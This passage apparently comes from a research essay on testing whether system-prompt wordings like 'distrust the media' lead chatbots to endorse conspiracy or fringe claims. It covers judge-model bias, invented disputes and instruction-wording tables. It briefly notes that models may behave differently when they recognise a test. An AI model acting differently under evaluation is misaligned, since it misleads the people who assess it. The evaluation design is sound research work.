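As in Goldman's eclipse example, a tester could avoid relying on labellers by asking questions that anyone will be able to settle later, such as whether another laboratory will get the same result when it repeats a published experiment, or whether an official forecast will prove accurate. The tester would record the model's answers and score them once the results are in. This would take months or years, by which time the model might be obsolete. The method also excludes many important disputes that no single event will settle.

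Waiting would also avoid testing models on claims whose outcomes they learned in training. Once a heterodox claim is widely known to be true, it is no longer heterodox, and a model trained on the later reports can repeat the verdict. Asking today's models about the National Security Agency, for example, tests their memory. An older model, trained before the truth came out, would be a fairer subject, though it may respond to instructions differently from current ones.

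Another way to avoid this is to test models on events that happened after their training ended. Kanaan and colleagues used such events to make it harder for models to rely on remembered fact-checks. These events may also be harder for models in other ways. Kanaan and colleagues cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues that found models more susceptible to misinformation about such events.

A tester could also invent the whole dispute. The model would read a fictional expert report, a dissenting analysis and the data behind them, and in some versions the data would support the dissenter. The tester would then know the right answer in advance, and the model could not have seen it in training. But an invented newspaper may not trigger any associations the model has with real ones, so a test of media distrust needs both real and invented cases.

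### Judges, recognised tests and long conversations

A test with thousands of open-ended answers needs a program or another model to score them, and both have biases. Kanaan and colleagues used a model to select believable stories. When the topic and event were the same, it accepted 90% of third-person reports but only 45% of stories containing an instruction to the reader. Simpler scoring methods also make errors. Cacioli matched models' answers against lists of accepted ones, and a human check found that this missed about 30% of the correct answers, often because the list was incomplete or the model's answer was wordy.

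A judge model biased towards official positions would be especially damaging, because it would mark correct dissent as wrong. The tester should hide the system prompt from the judge and check its verdicts against human ones for each of the four kinds of claim, since a judge that does well on the moon landings may do badly on true heterodox claims.

The judge also has to recognise endorsement by insinuation. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) describes how a speaker can spread a claim without asserting it, by saying that some people think vaccines cause cancer and that listeners should look into it. A judge that counts only outright assertions would pass a chatbot that did this, but counting every mention would fail a chatbot that described the claim to refute it.

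Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a list of famous conspiracy theories is easy to recognise as one. The tester could instead place each claim inside an ordinary task, such as planning a lesson or checking a draft, and use topics less familiar than the moon landings. If a model rejects a claim in a quiz but includes it in a lesson plan, the quiz result is weak evidence of what users will see.

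Long conversations are harder still to test, because an instruction's effect can weaken over many turns while the influence of the model's own earlier replies grows. The tester could ask about the same claim after one, ten and thirty turns of unrelated talk. To separate the two effects, the tester could keep the instruction in place but replace the model's earlier replies with ones the same model gave without it. If the model then stops endorsing a fringe claim, its earlier replies were sustaining the endorsement.

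### Sample instructions

The wording of an instruction may matter as much as its aim, so testers should compare common wordings with more precise ones. The more precise wordings in this table are proposals to test, and each has a plausible way of failing.

| Common wording | Alternative | How the alternative could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Distrust the media." | "Weigh each source by its record on this kind of question." | The model may not know the record and may invent one. |
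| "Think independently." | "Give the experts' view and your confidence in it. Depart from it only for a reason you can name." | The model may be able to find a reason for anything. |
| "Don't be afraid to be politically incorrect." | "State well-supported facts even if they may offend. Offence is not evidence for or against a claim." | Mentioning offence may still bring out a provocative character. |
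| "Don't give in to the user." | "Recheck your answer when the user objects, and change it if the evidence or your reasoning supports the change." | The model may treat repeated objections as evidence. |

The alternative to distrusting the media requires track records, the kind of evidence Goldman values most, but he admits that novices can only occasionally find an expert's record. A chatbot that searches the web might find an outlet's corrections or a forecaster's past predictions, but it would seldom find a score for "this kind of question". When it finds nothing, it should say so, and a tester should check that it does.

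These alternatives differ from the common wordings in both policy and voice. Extending the earlier test of voice to four versions of the media instruction would separate their effects.

| | Neutral voice | Hostile voice |
|---|---|---|
| Discount all news reports | "Give news reports no weight." | "Never believe a word the lying media print." |
| Judge by record | "Weigh each source by its record on this kind of question." | "The media lie all the time, so check an outlet's record before you believe a word." |

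If fringe claims increase along the top row, the policy is causing the increase, and if they increase down the right-hand column, the voice is causing it. The bottom right version is the most informative because it expresses a sensible policy in the voice of someone who hates the press.

Familiar slogans need particular caution. Ballantyne and colleagues traced "do your own research" back at least to Bill Cooper, an American conspiracy theorist and radio broadcaster, who told followers to "read everything, believe nothing until you can prove it with your own research". Taken literally, this advice would rule out most of what Cooper taught, including the claim that President Kennedy's driver shot him with a weapon made by aliens. A model that followed the slogan literally would become extremely skeptical, while one that imitated the people who use it might adopt conspiracy theories like Cooper's.

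Asking a model to be humble could also backfire. *Too humble for words* discusses findings that making people feel intellectually humble sometimes leads them to reject expert testimony. The suggested explanation is that humility prompts people to think harder and apply a rule they hold in theory, that they should accept important claims only after assessing them themselves. They then become less confident about difficult subjects. Models are trained on plenty of advice to think for oneself, so the instruction "be humble about what you know" should be tested too, even though it sounds like the opposite of contrarianism.
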